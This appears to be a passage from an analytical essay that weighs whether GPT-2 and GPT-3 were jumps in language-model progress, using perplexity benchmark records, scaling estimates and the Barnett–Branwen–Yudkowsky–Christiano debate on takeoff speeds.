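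*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of computation. A better balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at any scale contributed 2.6. That leaves a factor of about 350 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 for the Transformer. With very little computation, the total gain could be only 20-fold.

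If that is right, the effects of spending and method are hard to separate. A huge budget improved scores much more with a Transformer than with an LSTM, so OpenAI could not have reached GPT-2's scores just by scaling up the models that held the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 records. The paper also concludes that progress comes in long periods of refinement, interrupted by rare changes of design.

But the Transformer predated GPT-2, and a Transformer already held the WikiText-103 record. LSTMs still held the records on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, so GPT-2's lead there reflects a different design, more text and a bigger budget. The newer work therefore weakens the claim that GPT-2's results came only from more spending, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself was a breakthrough in method.

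### One or two years ahead

The case for a real but small lead comes mainly from Matthew Barnett, a forecaster of AI progress. In 2021 he commented on a transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance. He posted a chart of Penn Treebank scores whose last dip was GPT-3. He called GPT-3 a discontinuity, "but not a very shocking one", and thought ordinary progress would have reached the same point in another year or two.

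That is the same quantity as AI Impacts' discontinuity, so the standard calculation can check it. GPT-3 lowered the zero-shot record from 35.76 to 20.5, and it came 1.28 years after GPT-2:

| Earlier records used for the rate | Log scale | Raw scale |
|---|---|---|
| 92.0 (mid-2012) to 46.54, leaving out GPT-2 | 3.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 92.0 (mid-2012) to GPT-2's 35.76 | 2.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 78.4 (September 2014) to GPT-2's 35.76 | 1.9 years | 0.3 years |
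| 46.54 (September 2018) to GPT-2's 35.76 | 0.4 years late | 0.7 years late |

Barnett doesn't give a rate, a starting date or a scale. On the log scale, his figure of one or two years implies that "ordinary progress" ran at 0.17 to 0.24 a year. That is clearly faster than the 0.11 a year before GPT-2, but it fits a trend that starts in 2014 and includes GPT-2.

Including GPT-2 in the trend is the weak point because, if GPT-2 was itself a jump, counting it as ordinary progress makes GPT-3's jump look smaller. Measured from the last record before GPT-2, at the 2012–2018 rate of progress, GPT-3 was 5.8 years ahead.

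Ordinary progress also seems unlikely to have reached GPT-3's score at all. At their pace from late 2017 to September 2019, models trained only on Penn Treebank would have needed about 24 more years. Barnett's estimate makes sense only if other teams would soon have trained large models on text from outside that dataset, as NVIDIA did with Megatron-LM in 2019.

Barnett did not give a figure for GPT-2, but his conclusion holds fairly well for it on Penn Treebank, where the long-window estimate is 2.0 years. He also wrote that other tasks show "basically the same thing", but this isn't true of GPT-2, whose log-scale estimates range from a week on WikiText-103 to 16 years on WikiText-2 with the short window.

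### Perplexity as the wrong measure

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had argued early on that scaling would keep working, thought Barnett's chart focused on the wrong question. Even if OpenAI had moved the record forward by two years, Branwen saw no reason to care about that number by itself. Branwen argued that GPT-3 mattered because it could do new things, and that nobody could have predicted from Penn Treebank scores what those things would be, when they would appear, or that a slightly lower score would make a model useful.

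Branwen argues that perplexity improves smoothly because it averages over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which may improve suddenly. For example, suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1/100 to nearly 1. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average negative log-probability falls by only 0.0005, which would lower a perplexity of 35.76 to 35.74.

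These remarks are about GPT-3, but Branwen also applied the argument to GPT-2. He asked whether anyone in 2018 had predicted what a model with 1.5 billion parameters would be able to do. Barnett had no such prediction. He replied that he had only claimed that people could predict when models would reach a given score, and that Branwen's question was much more specific.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most direct claim, that "GPT-2 was shocking" and that GPT-3 then added to the shock. He didn't see how to discuss that with someone who looks only at a smooth perplexity curve. People want to know when AI will reach particular milestones, which are hard to define in advance. In the same discussion, he and Christiano also debated whether single ingredients make large differences, and Yudkowsky suggested Transformers as "the key to text prediction".

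Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the wider dispute, gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Someone who later found the right scale would see the same steady growth in both years.

### Charting tasks and naming jumps

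Barnett replied that critics who expect jumps in abilities should choose one, define it precisely and bet on it. Christiano similarly offered to use trends to forecast benchmark scores, the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and asked Yudkowsky to propose something else if those were the wrong measures. Christiano wrote that GPT-3 was much closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky's view implied.

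Another commenter argued that task scores usually follow perplexity. In a paper on a Google chatbot, for example, people's ratings of its answers for sensibleness and specificity rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. The commenter allowed that arithmetic might be an exception.

OpenAI's LAMBADA results offer a small test that involves GPT-2 directly:

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy | Points gained for each unit of log perplexity |
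|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 35.13 | 45.99% | – |
| 762M | 10.87 | 60.12% | 12.0 |
| 1,542M (GPT-2) | 8.63 | 63.24% | 13.5 |
| GPT-3 | 3.00 | 76.2% | 12.3 |

On LAMBADA, accuracy rose at a very steady rate as perplexity fell, which supports the gradualists. But the benchmark also supports Branwen. The stop-word filter raised GPT-2's accuracy by about ten points without changing its perplexity, and putting solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy by about as much. How people use a model can therefore matter as much as a large improvement in its predictions. LAMBADA is also an easy case for the gradualists, because accuracy and perplexity are measured on the same missing words.

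Edouard Harris suggested that smooth progress can still surprise people because developers increase model size in large steps. An ability that improves gradually with size can go from almost absent to half-complete between one model and the next. He gave arithmetic in GPT-3 as an example. Both sides could accept this account, since it explains why observers see a jump even when the underlying curve is smooth.

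A commenter called Vaniver made a more practical objection, that a Penn Treebank trend could help predict when language models would earn money only if someone knew what score a model needed before customers would pay for it. Barnett replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, so that kind of jump doesn't distinguish AI from other technologies. Vaniver answered that a big part of the problem was predicting when the jump would happen, and that people who can predict the benchmark may wrongly think they understand its economic effects too.

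Yudkowsky eventually named a possible jump, giving at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first said 4%, then 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky's forecast, but only by a factor of about two, since both men thought it unlikely. It is also weak evidence about GPT-2, because neither had made a comparable forecast before 2019.

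### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Better records of training budgets could show whether spending on language models jumped in 2018–2019. Testing many tasks on models of closely spaced sizes could show which abilities improve steadily as perplexity falls and which appear suddenly. It is harder to know how soon another team would have matched GPT-2 without OpenAI's example. Dai and colleagues had almost matched it on WikiText-103 a month earlier, but no team was close on the two smaller benchmarks.

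People could agree on those facts and still disagree about whether to count progress that came from spending more money, which is a matter of definition. AI Impacts counts it, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know how early a capability arrived. Someone judging whether AI research produces sudden breakthroughs has good reason to leave it out.

Whether the jump counts also depends partly on how a suitable measure is defined. AI Impacts concluded that jumps of more than ten years are rare "on natural and desirable metrics". Perplexity is a natural metric because training directly reduces its logarithm. It is less clearly desirable, since hardly anyone wants low perplexity on old newspaper text for its own sake, and a model could score almost as well as GPT-2 on WikiText-103 with little information from outside Wikipedia.

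A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* doubted that calling progress continuous was useful, because with enough hindsight a researcher can usually find some measure that rose smoothly. The commenter preferred to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond, and gave the example of Western ships arriving in Tokugawa Japan. European ships had improved over centuries, but the Japanese had not followed that progress. By that standard, GPT-2 could be a break for someone who had never looked at a language modeling benchmark, even if it was an expected result for someone who had read the Transformer-XL paper the month before.
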